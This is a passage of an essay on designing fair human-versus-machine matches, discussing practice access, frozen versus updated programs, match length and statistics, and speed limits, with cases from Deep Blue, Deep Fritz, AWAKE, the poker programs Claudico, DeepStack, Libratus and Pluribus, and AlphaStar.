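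Game six shows how access to Deep Blue itself would have helped Kasparov. On his seventh move he played a known mistake that let Deep Blue give up a knight for a pawn and a strong attack, and he resigned twelve moves later. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two moves in the wrong order. Hsu calls it a gamble, and says an account of someone easily beating a computer from the same position had appeared shortly before the match. An international master later tried the position against the commercial programs and beat them all. Those programs took back a pawn at the first chance and let the attack go, but Deep Blue scored the exposed king highly enough to keep attacking. Hsu's team had come across the exact position about two months earlier and had a grandmaster check it.

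Practice against similar machines is a poor substitute for practice against the one in the match. If Hsu is right, Kasparov used an exploit that worked on the computers he had been able to study but failed on the one he was playing. Similarly, the program trained to beat KataGo mostly failed against other Go programs.

### Did the terms cost him the match?

Kasparov complained in Time mainly about IBM's control of the match. He said IBM was player, organiser, arbiter and sponsor, and had not given him the printouts of the machine's calculations that he asked for. But he added that he had accepted the conditions and that the fault was his. Schaeffer and Plaat grant that IBM was paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial, though they don't doubt the officials' honesty. They also note that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

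They attribute the loss to a much better machine, bad preparation and bad openings, but they still think Kasparov played the better chess. Other experts blame his nerves. Six games are too few to settle which of these mattered most. The lack of access did affect his preparation and openings, since he prepared against the wrong programs and chose openings to exploit weaknesses that IBM's grandmasters had spent months removing. This doesn't prove that he would have won with a copy of the machine, but a copy would have shown him before the match how well Deep Blue played closed positions.

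The match can therefore support a claim about IBM's whole effort. *Man vs Machine*, on Kasparov's website, describes the format as machine and humans against one human. The description is fair because people could reprogram the machine between games. Showing that a fixed program was stronger than the world champion would have required different terms, some of which Kasparov requested. He proposed ten games over twenty days, an independent organiser, and the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent with his representative present. He did not ask IBM to freeze the program, so it might have changed between the logged games and the first game against him. IBM's team would not commit to a rematch, and the company retired Deep Blue.

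### Kramnik's advance copy

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, played Deep Fritz over eight games in Bahrain in October 2002. He had a copy of the program to work with beforehand, which Kasparov had not had before playing Deep Blue in 1997. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik recalls running Fritz on a laptop through the games of the 1997 match. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue about nine times in ten when the move depended on deep calculation, and usually a slightly better one when it depended on judgement. Kramnik concluded that Fritz, which would run on a faster computer in the match, would be a stronger opponent than Kasparov had faced.

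He also knew what kind of game to look for. Karsten Müller, who annotated the first game for ChessBase (Mueller 2002), expected him to aim for closed positions. Kramnik exchanged queens early, which takes the most dangerous attacking piece off the board. The old advice contained a conflict, because fewer pieces mean fewer legal moves, so a program can search deeper after exchanges. But many endgames depend on plans of twenty moves or more, which even a deeper search could miss.

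The game list in *Brains in Bahrain (2002)* and ChessBase's reports give the course of the match:

| After game | Result of that game | Kramnik | Deep Fritz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | draw | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | Kramnik wins | 1½ | ½ |
| 3 | Kramnik wins | 2½ | ½ |
| 4 | draw | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Deep Fritz wins | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Deep Fritz wins | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | draw | 3½ | 3½ |
| 8 | draw | 4 | 4 |

Kramnik scored 75% over the first four games, which implies a lead of about 191 Elo points, and 25% over the last four, which implies a deficit of the same size. Anyone who saw only one half of the match would have badly misjudged the gap between the players.

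The copy may explain the good half of the match and the Fritz team's learning the bad half, but this is uncertain. ChessBase's *Fritz Tries a New Twist and Earns a Draw in Game 4* (2002) reported that after game four the team had decided to avoid queen exchanges as well as closed positions. Developers can apply a lesson like that without changing the search, by choosing openings that lead to other kinds of position. A contract that freezes the program but not the opening book therefore still lets the opponent change during the match.

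But the two losses look more like human error than the result of repairs to the program. In game five, with fifteen minutes left for six moves, Kramnik tried to escape a long and possibly lost endgame and lost a piece, in what ChessBase (2002) called the worst blunder of his career. In game six, leading by a point, he sacrificed material in an attack and lost. A ChessBase writer soon thought he might have found a draw that Kramnik had missed. A copy of the program can show a player which positions to aim for, but he can still misplay a position when he is tired or short of time.

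Kramnik lost his second match against Deep Fritz in 2006, and he thinks that by about 2010 humans had no chance left. In 2002, access to the program helped an equal opponent find positions that suited him. But against a program hundreds of rating points stronger, access helps a person only if the program has a weakness they can exploit or starts with a handicap.

### A frozen program with a known trap

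Japan's Denō-sen was a series of matches between computer programs and professional players of shogi, a relative of chess. Its organisers chose the opposite terms from IBM's. For the 2015 matches, the professionals received the programs to practise against, and the developers could not change the programs after handing them over.

Amateurs found a weakness in AWAKE, one of the strongest shogi programs of the time, before its match against a professional. If the human left a certain gap in his own camp, AWAKE would drop a bishop into it. The move seemed to gain ground, but the human could surround the bishop and capture it some moves later, another case of the horizon effect. An amateur won with this trap at a public event where the organisers offered a prize for beating the program. Chikara Akutsu, the professional who faced AWAKE in the last game of the 2015 series, set the same trap. AWAKE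 dropped the bishop, and its developer resigned on its behalf after 21 moves, counting both sides.

The developer objected that a professional had won with a trick that amateurs had already made public. The objection has some merit, because the developer had known about the fault and could not repair it, while Akutsu could learn from anyone who had played the program. A person who fell for a trap in public would not fall for it again a few weeks later. Spectators also learned little about how AWAKE would have played the other hundred or so moves of a normal shogi game.

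Akutsu's defenders can reply that he kept to rules that both sides had agreed to. Professionals also study their human opponents for bad habits, and exploiting those habits isn't considered unfair. The trap also exposed a flaw in the program. This version of AWAKE would drop a bishop into a bad square whenever an opponent set the trap, which matters to anyone who relies on the program against opponents who want to beat it.

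Both sides are right, but about different quantities. In the notation of the previous section, Akutsu's win is evidence about P(k), AWAKE's average score after its opponents have practised against it, and about W, its worst case. It gives almost no evidence about A, the average against people who play it normally. The win was a good reason to doubt that any frozen program could keep beating professionals who had a copy at home, but would have been a poor reason to rank AWAKE below professionals in ordinary shogi.

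An organiser who wants to test playing strength and still give the human access to the machine can allow repairs until a fixed date, then hand over the repaired version with enough time to study it. This lets the developer fix publicly known faults and the human look for new ones. The organiser can also let the machine change during the match, as the poker program Libratus did each night in 2017, but then the result also measures how well the repairs keep up with the faults the human finds.

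### Odds games against Leela Chess Zero

Chess players now get a close game by taking a handicap, as Go players always have. Since 2024, the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, have run versions on the website Lichess that start without a knight, a rook or even their queen. An ordinary network is badly suited to this because it learned from roughly level games. It scores almost every move from such a start as losing, so it has little basis for choosing the one that would trouble a human most. The developers therefore trained networks on games that begin with the piece missing.

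Starting a knight ahead also changes the human's best plan. Every even exchange helps the human, because the extra knight counts for more as the board empties. The human should therefore trade pieces and keep the position simple, while the machine needs to keep pieces on the board and complicate the game. Locking the board, which worked against Rybka, would give the machine time to manoeuvre in closed positions, which search programs used to handle badly but self-taught networks handle well.

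Anyone can play as many of these games as they like, which is access Kasparov never had. But the developers can replace the network at any time, so a player's improvement over a hundred games could reflect learning, a change of network, or both. Anyone using such games as evidence should record the version, handicap size and time limit with each result, and should compare a player's early and late games only against the same version.

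### Which claim each set of terms supports

| What the human may study | Whether the machine may change | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of its recent games | Developers may alter it between games | Deep Blue, 1997 | The machine and its team together beat this player, who had not seen it play |
| None of its recent games | Frozen | A first meeting with a fixed program | This version's score against a strong player who has to learn it during the match |
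| A copy to practise with | Program fixed, but the team may choose new openings | A match on Kramnik's terms with only the opening book left open | This version's score against a prepared player, with part of its play still able to adapt |
| A copy to practise with | Frozen | AWAKE, 2015 | This version's score against someone who has looked for its exploits |
| Unlimited public games | Versions recorded | Leela odds games, if players log the network | How quickly people of a given strength learn to beat one version at one handicap |

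## Run enough games to see the human learn

Practice doesn't stop when a match starts. Every game against a frozen machine teaches the human something about it, so the longer the match, the more of its games come from a practised opponent. If h_k is, as before, a person who has already played k games against machine M, the average score over a match of n games is

S(n) = (1/n) × [V(M, h_0) + V(M, h_1) + … + V(M, h_(n−1))].

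If the human learns nothing during a match, their expected score is the same in every game, and a longer match only measures it more precisely. If the human finds an exploit in game 40, a 30-game match ends before it can affect the score, while a 300-game match includes its effect, so the two results can differ and both be correct.

Poker is the best example. From 2015 to 2019, researchers ran four large matches between programs and professionals, and they had to plan the number of hands carefully because luck plays such a large part in the game.

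### How luck hides skill at poker

Three of the four matches used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. A player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise by any amount up to all their chips. Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, and a professional should aim to win at least 50 (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*).

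A skill advantage of 50 mbb/g is a twentieth of a big blind per hand, while one hand can cost a player 200 big blinds. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, ran a million hands between two copies of the same program and found that the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds, or 13,000 mbb. The standard error of an average over n hands is that figure divided by √n. To measure a win rate to within 50 mbb/g either way, with 95% confidence, an organiser would need

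n = (1.96 × 13,000 / 50)² ≈ 260,000 hands,

which is more than twice as many as the longest of the four matches.

Duplicate dealing removes some of the luck. The organiser deals every hand twice, to two humans who each face the machine, and swaps the cards the second time. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives the example of a human who holds two aces against the machine's two kings and wins $5,000. The human's partner, holding the kings against the machine's aces, loses $10,000. The machine is therefore $5,000 ahead over the two hands, although the first hand alone looks like good play by the human. The partners have to sit apart so that neither can tell the other what the machine is holding. Duplicate dealing cancels less luck when the two hands develop differently, for example when one ends in an early fold.

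AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, corrects each hand for luck afterwards. Suppose the last shared card will help the machine one time in five. Someone estimates that the hand will then be worth 10 big blinds to the machine, and −1 if the card doesn't come. Before the card appears, the hand is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2 big blinds.

The correction is the value before the event minus the value after it. If the card comes, the evaluator subtracts 8.8 big blinds from the machine's result, and if it doesn't, the evaluator adds 2.2. The average correction is 0.2 × (−8.8) + 0.8 × 2.2 = 0, so over many hands it can't favour either side. This holds even if the estimates of 10 and −1 are bad, because the chance of each card is known, though bad estimates leave more noise in the result.

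AIVAT applies the same correction to the machine's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because its developers know the probability of each. It also averages over all the private cards the machine could have held, since the human couldn't see them and would have acted the same way regardless. It can't correct for the human's choices because nobody knows their probabilities. In the million-hand test, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, which reduces the number of hands needed from 260,000 to about 25,000. Researchers are still improving the method, and *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives the cost of long matches against human experts as a reason.

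These corrections make the result of a short match more precise, but they don't give the human more practice against the machine. A professional who plays 3,000 hands has still seen only 3,000 hands of its play.

### Claudico: 80,000 hands and a disputed tie

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading poker specialists at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. Each specialist played 20,000 hands with duplicate dealing, and the members of each pair sat in different rooms. They knew they were playing a program, and *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) reports that they had been able to watch its predecessor play. They played from 11 in the morning until 10 at night and then, on many nights, studied the day's hands for several hours to find weaknesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence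 bot vs. the poker pros* (2015).

Claudico had a weakness that suited this kind of study. It worked with a limited list of bet sizes and treated any other bet as one of the nearest sizes on the list. In one hand a human raised by slightly less than the smallest size on the list, and Claudico treated the raise as a call. From then on it had the wrong pot size, and it folded a good hand after putting in about three-quarters of its chips. Ganzfried, who helped build the program, writes that such mistakes can add up against people who know of them and try to cause them. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, thought this was Claudico's biggest weakness. Most of the programs Claudico played in testing didn't adapt to it, so its developers had no idea what to expect from people who would.

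The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 91.6 mbb/g. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level, and the university called the match a statistical tie. Polk doubted that the developers would have called it a tie if they had been ahead. He had a point, because the best estimate put the humans ahead by nearly twice what professionals consider a sizeable margin, and the match was simply too short to rule out luck.

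The match was also too short to show whether the humans were learning. Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, reports that they led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. Accounts of the halfway score differ, but if this one is right, they won at 149 mbb/g up to that point and only 28 mbb/g afterwards, whereas learning would have raised their win rate. Changes to the program could explain the drop, since the developers removed very large bets from part of its play partway through the match and a supercomputer kept refining its strategy throughout. Fatigue could also explain it, since the players were tired and one of them said near the end that they all just wanted to finish.

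It is also possible that nothing changed. Each half of a match has √2 times the standard error of the whole match, so the difference between the halves has twice the standard error of the whole. For Claudico that is roughly 100 mbb/g, so a fall of 121 mbb/g is only a little more than one standard error. Detecting a change between two halves takes four times as many games as detecting an overall margin of the same size.

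The prize money did little to reward joint learning. Each player received $10,000, and they shared another $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer. Bjorn Li, who won 529,033 chips, earned about $44,700, and Jason Les, who lost 80,482, earned $10,000. If all four had used the same exploit to win another 500,000 chips each, their pay would not have changed. They pooled what they learned anyway, but an organiser who wants the humans to look for exploits together should pay for the group's total result.

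### DeepStack: many professionals, few hands each

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, played online against 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three who finished. They describe the schedule and the prizes in their account of recruitment, but not what the players were told about their opponent. The players could not have confused DeepStack with another opponent, because it was the only one in the study.

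DeepStack won 492 mbb/g over 44,852 hands against the professionals, a little over four standard errors from zero. After correction with AIVAT, the win rate was 486 mbb/g, more than 20 standard errors from zero. AIVAT worked better here than in its first tests because DeepStack's estimates of what each hand was worth were good. It cut the standard deviation by 85%, so 3,000 corrected hands were as precise as about 130,000 uncorrected ones.

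Only 11 of the 33 players finished. DeepStack won 394 mbb/g against them and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of the 11 lost by an estimated 70 mbb/g. By subtraction, the 22 who stopped early lost about 740 mbb/g, almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Perhaps the weaker players gave up, or players with no chance of a prize stopped trying, as some teams did against OpenAI Five. Either way, the 394 is a better guide to DeepStack's strength against professionals who were trying to win.

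The same 394 figure is little guide to how DeepStack would do against practised opponents. Its strategy didn't change during the study, so players had a fixed target to learn, but 3,000 hands is a tenth of what each professional played against Libratus a few weeks later. Moravčík and colleagues looked for weaknesses by computer instead, with a method that uses a program's probabilities to pick a good reply to each of its actions. The method beat earlier poker programs by more than 3,000 mbb/g but lost to DeepStack by over 350. As with the attacks on KataGo, one attacker's failure is weak evidence of how the program would do against the strongest possible attacker.

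DeepStack won by a larger margin than Libratus later did, but this doesn't make it the stronger program. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. Their own program, Libratus, played four people who did.

### Libratus: repairs overnight

Libratus succeeded Claudico at Carnegie Mellon and played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017, again in Pittsburgh. The four specialists, two of whom had played Claudico, were guaranteed $20,000 each and shared a further $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst of the four. Libratus won by an average of 147 mbb/g and beat each of them. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/g.

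The professionals who played Libratus studied and planned strategy together throughout the event (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*), spending hours each night going over the day's hands (TribLive, *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, 2017). They learned to bet more aggressively early in a hand, which Carnegie Mellon explains as a way to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. The match rules also let the humans use clues from how long Libratus took to act, but did not let Libratus use theirs (Sandholm and Brown, *Science AMA Series*, 2017).

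But they lacked the display of statistics about each opponent that professionals normally use online. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) quotes Daniel McAulay as saying that without it "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not". When they suspected that Libratus was folding less, they played on until they could check the day's hands in the evening, and he said that the delay cost them a lot of money. Rules about what the human may study should therefore cover the tools allowed during play as well as the records available beforehand.

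Libratus changed every night too. Like Claudico, it planned its early betting around a list of bet sizes. After each day's play, it chose three of the humans' bet sizes, based on how often they had used them in the first betting round and how far each was from the nearest size on its list. A supercomputer worked out responses to them overnight, and any response it had solved well enough by morning became part of the strategy. Libratus used the humans' bets to find gaps in its strategy, but the new responses were meant to hold against anyone, not to exploit these four people's mistakes. The exception was one riskier kind of repair, which Libratus used only against players who chose the relevant bet size most of the time.

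People can reasonably disagree about whether the professionals played one opponent or twenty. The case for one is that the developers built the repair procedure into the program and described it as one of its three main parts. Nobody rewrote the strategy after a bad day, as IBM's team could with Deep Blue. A human professional who fixes a bad habit overnight is still the same player. On this view, a learning system played four humans who were also learning, and won.

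The humans were arguably playing several opponents, because part of the strategy they were trying to learn changed from one day to the next. If they found a gap on Tuesday and a repair closed it by Wednesday, we can't tell from the match how much they would have won by exploiting it for two more weeks. We also can't tell much about how the first day's version of Libratus would do against people with 30,000 hands of practice against it, or how the last day's version would, since nobody had practised against that one.

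I'd count it as one system but not one strategy, and I'd attribute the result to that system, including its nightly access to a supercomputer.

Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that both sides adapted, and offer their confidence figures only as a rough guide to the variance. To measure each side's adaptation separately, an organiser could keep a copy of the AI from the first day and have the humans play some of each day's hands against it, without telling them which version they faced. Changes in their scores against the old copy would show how much the humans had learned, and the gap between their scores against the two versions would show how much the repairs had helped.

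### Pluribus: one machine among five people

In 2019, Pluribus, a program Carnegie Mellon built with Facebook, played six-player poker against professionals. In the main experiment, one copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five humans at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that the humans played under aliases and did not know each other's identities, but that nobody tried to hide which player was Pluribus. The program did not adapt to its opponents, so they faced a fixed strategy and knew which player was using it.

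They had little reason or opportunity to study it, though. Under the rules, they were not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was running, so they could not hold evening meetings like those in Pittsburgh. They earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their results against the whole table, so taking chips from another human paid as well as taking them from Pluribus. The professionals played about 3,850 hands each on average, and at a six-player table most of a player's hands barely involve any one opponent. Facebook (2019) says that the experts had ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt, which seems generous given that each specialist played 30,000 hands one-on-one against Libratus.

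After correction with AIVAT, Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/g with a standard error of 25.0. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the machine was ahead, and got a p-value of 0.028. An ordinary 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97. The players played 13 more hands than planned, and including them raises the win rate to 50.9. That probably explains Facebook's p-value of 0.021, which matches a win rate of 50.9 with the same standard error. Because 13 hands can change the result this much, the organiser has to fix the stopping point in advance, as Brown and Sandholm did.

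In a second experiment, professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias lost 40 mbb/g and Chris Ferguson lost 25, with standard errors of about 20. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, lost 5 with a standard error of 10, which is compatible with a small loss, an even contest or a small win.

| Match | Hands per professional | Machine's margin (mbb/g) | Uncertainty | Did the machine change? |
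|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 20,000 | −92 | Significant at 90%, not at 95% | Yes, partway through |
| DeepStack, 2016 | Up to 3,000 | +486 | More than 20 standard errors from zero | No |
| Libratus, 2017 | 30,000 | +147 | Standard error about 40 | Yes, every night |
| Pluribus with five humans, 2019 | About 3,850 | +48 | Standard error 25 | No |

None of the four matches gave professionals tens of thousands of hands against a program that stayed the same. The people who played the two fixed programs had little time to learn, and the programs in the two long matches changed.

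### Open tests and the people who come back

A public event can reach far more opponents than a casino match, but most of them leave before they learn anything. At OpenAI's Dota event, one team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, and those wins made up almost a quarter of the program's losses. Teams won under 1% of their games on average, so luck can't explain the streak. So many teams took part that one found a method, and its ten wins showed that the method kept working.

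Organisers of such events could report the machine's score in each team's first game, second game and so on. But winning teams have more reason to keep playing, so the machine's score could fall with game number even if no team improved. It would be fairer to take only the teams that played at least ten games and compare their early games with their late ones.

Google DeepMind's researchers tested the effect of practice directly. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to capture each other's flags. The agents learned from the pixels on the screen and the game's points, and a program generated a new map for each five-minute game. In a tournament on maps that were new to everyone,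 teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only 5% of the time.

The researchers then let two professional games testers, who could talk freely to each other, play continuously against one fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games, drew 6.3% and lost about 69%. Counting a draw as half a win, the agents had an Elo lead of about 160 points. The testers clearly did better than the tournament players, but practice may not be the only reason, since they were different people and could coordinate better.

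The main text gives one figure for the whole exercise. Four wins and one draw in 16 games would produce those percentages, and so would 36 wins and nine draws in 144 games, which is how many five-minute games fit into twelve hours. The 16-game result would be a noisy estimate of how the testers did at the end, while the 144-game result would include their first hour and so understate what they had learned by the last. A score for each hour would have shown how their results changed.

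The agents also had physical advantages that practice can't remove. They reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did. Humans were better at long range, which accounted for 17% of their hits but only 0.5% of the agents' hits. A practised team might well choose to fight at a distance, though the researchers don't say whether the testers did.

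### Getting used to a robot

In sport, people also learn by getting used to the machine, separately from finding its weaknesses. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), a robot won 45% of its matches. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against advanced ones. It won 72% of points against beginners, 50% against intermediate players and 34% against advanced players. The researchers suggest that in the first game people were still getting used to playing a robot with an unfamiliar paddle, under competitive pressure. Several players found the robot loud and intimidating.

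A player may do better in the second game because the noise no longer bothers them, or because they have noticed which shots the robot returns badly. Only the second kind of improvement is evidence of the robot's weaknesses. Warm-up games with the same paddle, against a person or a different robot, would let players get used to the equipment before the scored games. Any later improvement would then be more likely to come from learning how this robot plays.

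Robots have since become much stronger. Mukai, Adodin and Torrente (2026) report in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that Sony's robot Ace played nine professionals in the spring of 2026 and beat eight, including Miu Hirano, a former world number five. The matches followed international rules, apart from safety changes such as a ban on changing sides. Eight wins in nine is compatible with a true win rate from about 52% to almost 100%. The total also combines nine different people, so it can't show whether any of them would do better in later matches against Ace than in the first.

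### How many games it takes to detect learning

Suppose a frozen machine wins 90% of the games in the first half of a match and 70% in the second. With n games in each half, the evaluator can compare the difference with its standard error:

z = (0.9 − 0.7) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n + 0.7 × 0.3 / n) = 0.2 / √(0.3 / n).

A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 95% level. With 50 games per half, z is about 2.6, so the fall is unlikely to be luck. With five, it is about 0.8, which is too low to tell learning from chance.

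The same holds for whole games. Say the machine wins the first half of a ten-game match 5–0 and the second half 3–2. If its strength relative to the human never changed, both losses would fall in the second half 22% of the time (10 of 45 possible arrangements). The machine would have to lose four of the last five games before the pattern became convincing. So a single late human win, such as the professional MaNa's live victory over AlphaStar, can't establish that the human had learned to beat the machine.

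Even 100 games may not be enough, because the observed rates vary by chance. If the true rates in the two halves are 90% and 70%, 100 games would give a significant result only about 73% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the organiser needs about 59 games per half. Ten people who each play ten games supply as many games as one person who plays 100, but the organiser can then see only what people learn within ten games.

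Comparing the first half of a match with the second can also hide when the human learned. Suppose the machine wins 90% of the first 90 games, then the human finds an exploit and the machine wins only one of the last ten. The machine's score for the second half is 37 out of 50, or 74%, which looks like gradual improvement by the human. Scores for each block of ten games would show that the machine's results dropped suddenly after game 90. The last block matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on the machine.

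Organisers should therefore publish the result of every session, along with the version of the machine, the number of games each person had already played against it, and the tools and shared notes they could use. They should also publish the order of the games, so that others can group them differently. If the machine's score is still falling in the last session, the human was still learning when the match ended, and the machine's overall average overstates how well it would do against the same person the next day.

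## Limit the machine's speed and sight

Practice can teach people where a machine is weak, but it can't make them as fast as a program. In chess, Go and poker that hardly matters, because players take turns. In a real-time game both sides act at once, so the faster side gets more done. The organiser has to decide how fast the machine may act, how soon it may react and how much of the game it may see at a time.

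StarCraft II shows what happens without such limits. Players build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. An outnumbered player can win a battle by controlling each unit better, for example by making several fire at the same weak target, but people can do this for only a few units at a time. Korzekwa (2019) notes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that simple programs have controlled dozens of units individually for years, although they couldn't beat a skilled human. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the most successful earlier programs gave tens of thousands of commands a minute or viewed the whole map at once, which made some human strategies useless against them. They argue that removing the limits on speed and sight changes the game, which Blizzard designed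 for human hands and eyes.

Speed can also reveal that the opponent is an AI. A player who sees thirty units dodge in thirty directions at the same instant knows that no person is controlling them. In a blind match, this ends the blinding for that player. In an open match, the human can take it as a warning to avoid battles that reward fast control. Korzekwa points out that if AlphaStar had played at its original speed in its later anonymous test, that speed would probably have revealed it was an AI.

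Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), which counts every command, even one that repeats the last. StarCraft II also reports effective actions per minute, which leaves out commands that change nothing. An action-rate cap limits how many commands the machine may give in a given time. A reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the player's response to it. The camera view is the part of the map that fits on the screen. Players see the rest only on a small overview map and have to move the camera to look at it closely.

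### Ten wins behind closed doors

On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional player Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, by five games to none. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when it presented the games in a live broadcast.

StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units and strategies. This early AlphaStar could play only one race, Protoss, against itself, on a single map. TLO normally played another race, so in his five games the program faced a professional playing outside his speciality. MaNa was a Protoss specialist and ranked higher, so his defeat is better evidence of the program's strength. But five wins in five games are compatible with a true win rate as low as 48%.

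TLO and MaNa also had little chance to learn how their opponent played, because they faced 11 different versions of AlphaStar in 11 games, counting a later live game. DeepMind had trained hundreds of versions against one another and picked from the best. Training had pushed each version towards its own mix of units, so a lesson from one game might be useless in the next.

AlphaStar received a list of units and buildings, with their positions and damage, rather than a view of the screen. The list covered the whole map except areas its own units couldn't see. It gave commands by naming a unit and a coordinate, so it could never misclick. DeepMind had limited how quickly it could react and how often it could act, and said its speed was similar to a human's.

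### Why equal averages are not equal speed

Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, checked that claim with the replay files, which record every command. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. Over each player's fastest five seconds, AlphaStar ran at 495 APM and MaNa at 615, so the human looks faster on both measures.

MaNa and AlphaStar used their peak speeds differently. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. Korzekwa guesses that he may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. In those seconds it moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them close together, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable defenders, lifted others off the ground to disable them,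 and kept production going at home.

An average hides this difference because a player can save actions for the most important moments. Suppose two players each average 180 APM over ten minutes, or 1,800 actions. The first spreads them evenly, taking 15 every five seconds. The second plays at 163 APM for nine and a half minutes and at 500 APM in six bursts of five seconds. In each burst, the second player takes nearly 42 actions while the first takes 15.

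Human counts also include many actions that do nothing. In two games against StarCraft's built-in opponent, Korzekwa averaged 50 APM playing normally and 130 when he added pointless clicks and key presses. He thought both games went about equally well. Some other actions are easy to do quickly. Korzekwa examined ten seconds in which Serral, then one of the best players in the world, reached 600 APM, and found that about a third of the actions came from repeating a single key.

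For a fair comparison, Korzekwa looked at short bursts during combat. He used 15 tournament replays of players whom StarCraft fans had named as exceptionally fast, plus the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat, but usually peaked between 200 and 350 in a fight. He could not confidently find any professional above 450 in combat after excluding repeated clicks and orders to the base. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had a combat burst of about 500 APM or more. It averaged over 400 APM for five seconds in combat 14 times, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks.

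Korzekwa acknowledges that he decided by eye which moments counted as combat, that he isn't an expert player, and that his software misplaced some events by a few seconds, which matters because his windows are five seconds long. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to have created it, because AlphaStar's bursts were well beyond the usual professional range and it wasted none of its commands.

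Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won because of its speed, but he found the question much less clear-cut than DeepMind's critics had made it sound. The replays show how fast AlphaStar acted, but not whether it would have won if it had been slower. AlphaStar also had the advantage of seeing everything at once. Korzekwa's software ignores camera movements, so his counts leave out the effort MaNa put into looking around.

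### MaNa's live win

During the January broadcast, MaNa played one more game, against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera as a person does. He won by harassing AlphaStar with small raids to draw its army out of position, and it managed its units poorly in response.

One explanation is that the camera made the new version spend actions on looking and remember what was happening in places it could no longer see. Korzekwa noticed that it handled events on opposite sides of the map less well and divided its army less readily.

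The new version had also trained for half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December, and for about as long as those that beat TLO. In DeepMind's internal games, the versions that faced MaNa had beaten the versions that faced TLO 94% of the time. The weaker versions had still beaten TLO, a professional, 5–0, although he was playing an unfamiliar race.

It is also possible that AlphaStar had the same flaw all along and MaNa needed a few games to find it. Versions trained against one another learn to defend only against tactics that some version uses. If none of them raided as MaNa did, the December versions might have been vulnerable to such raids too.

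Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training are the more likely explanations, but doesn't rule out the flaw. The game can't show which explanation is right, because MaNa had gained five games of experience and a month to think about them, while DeepMind had changed both the interface and the training. To measure how much a camera weakens a machine's play, an organiser should change only the camera, keep the training equal, and play many games in each condition.

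### The 2019 rules

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously against the public on the European ladder. DeepMind worked with professional players and Blizzard staff to set new limits for this test. Vinyals and colleagues describe the limits and admit that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time human-computer matches".

They allowed AlphaStar at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window. Over a full minute that comes to

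22 × (60 / 5) = 264 actions.

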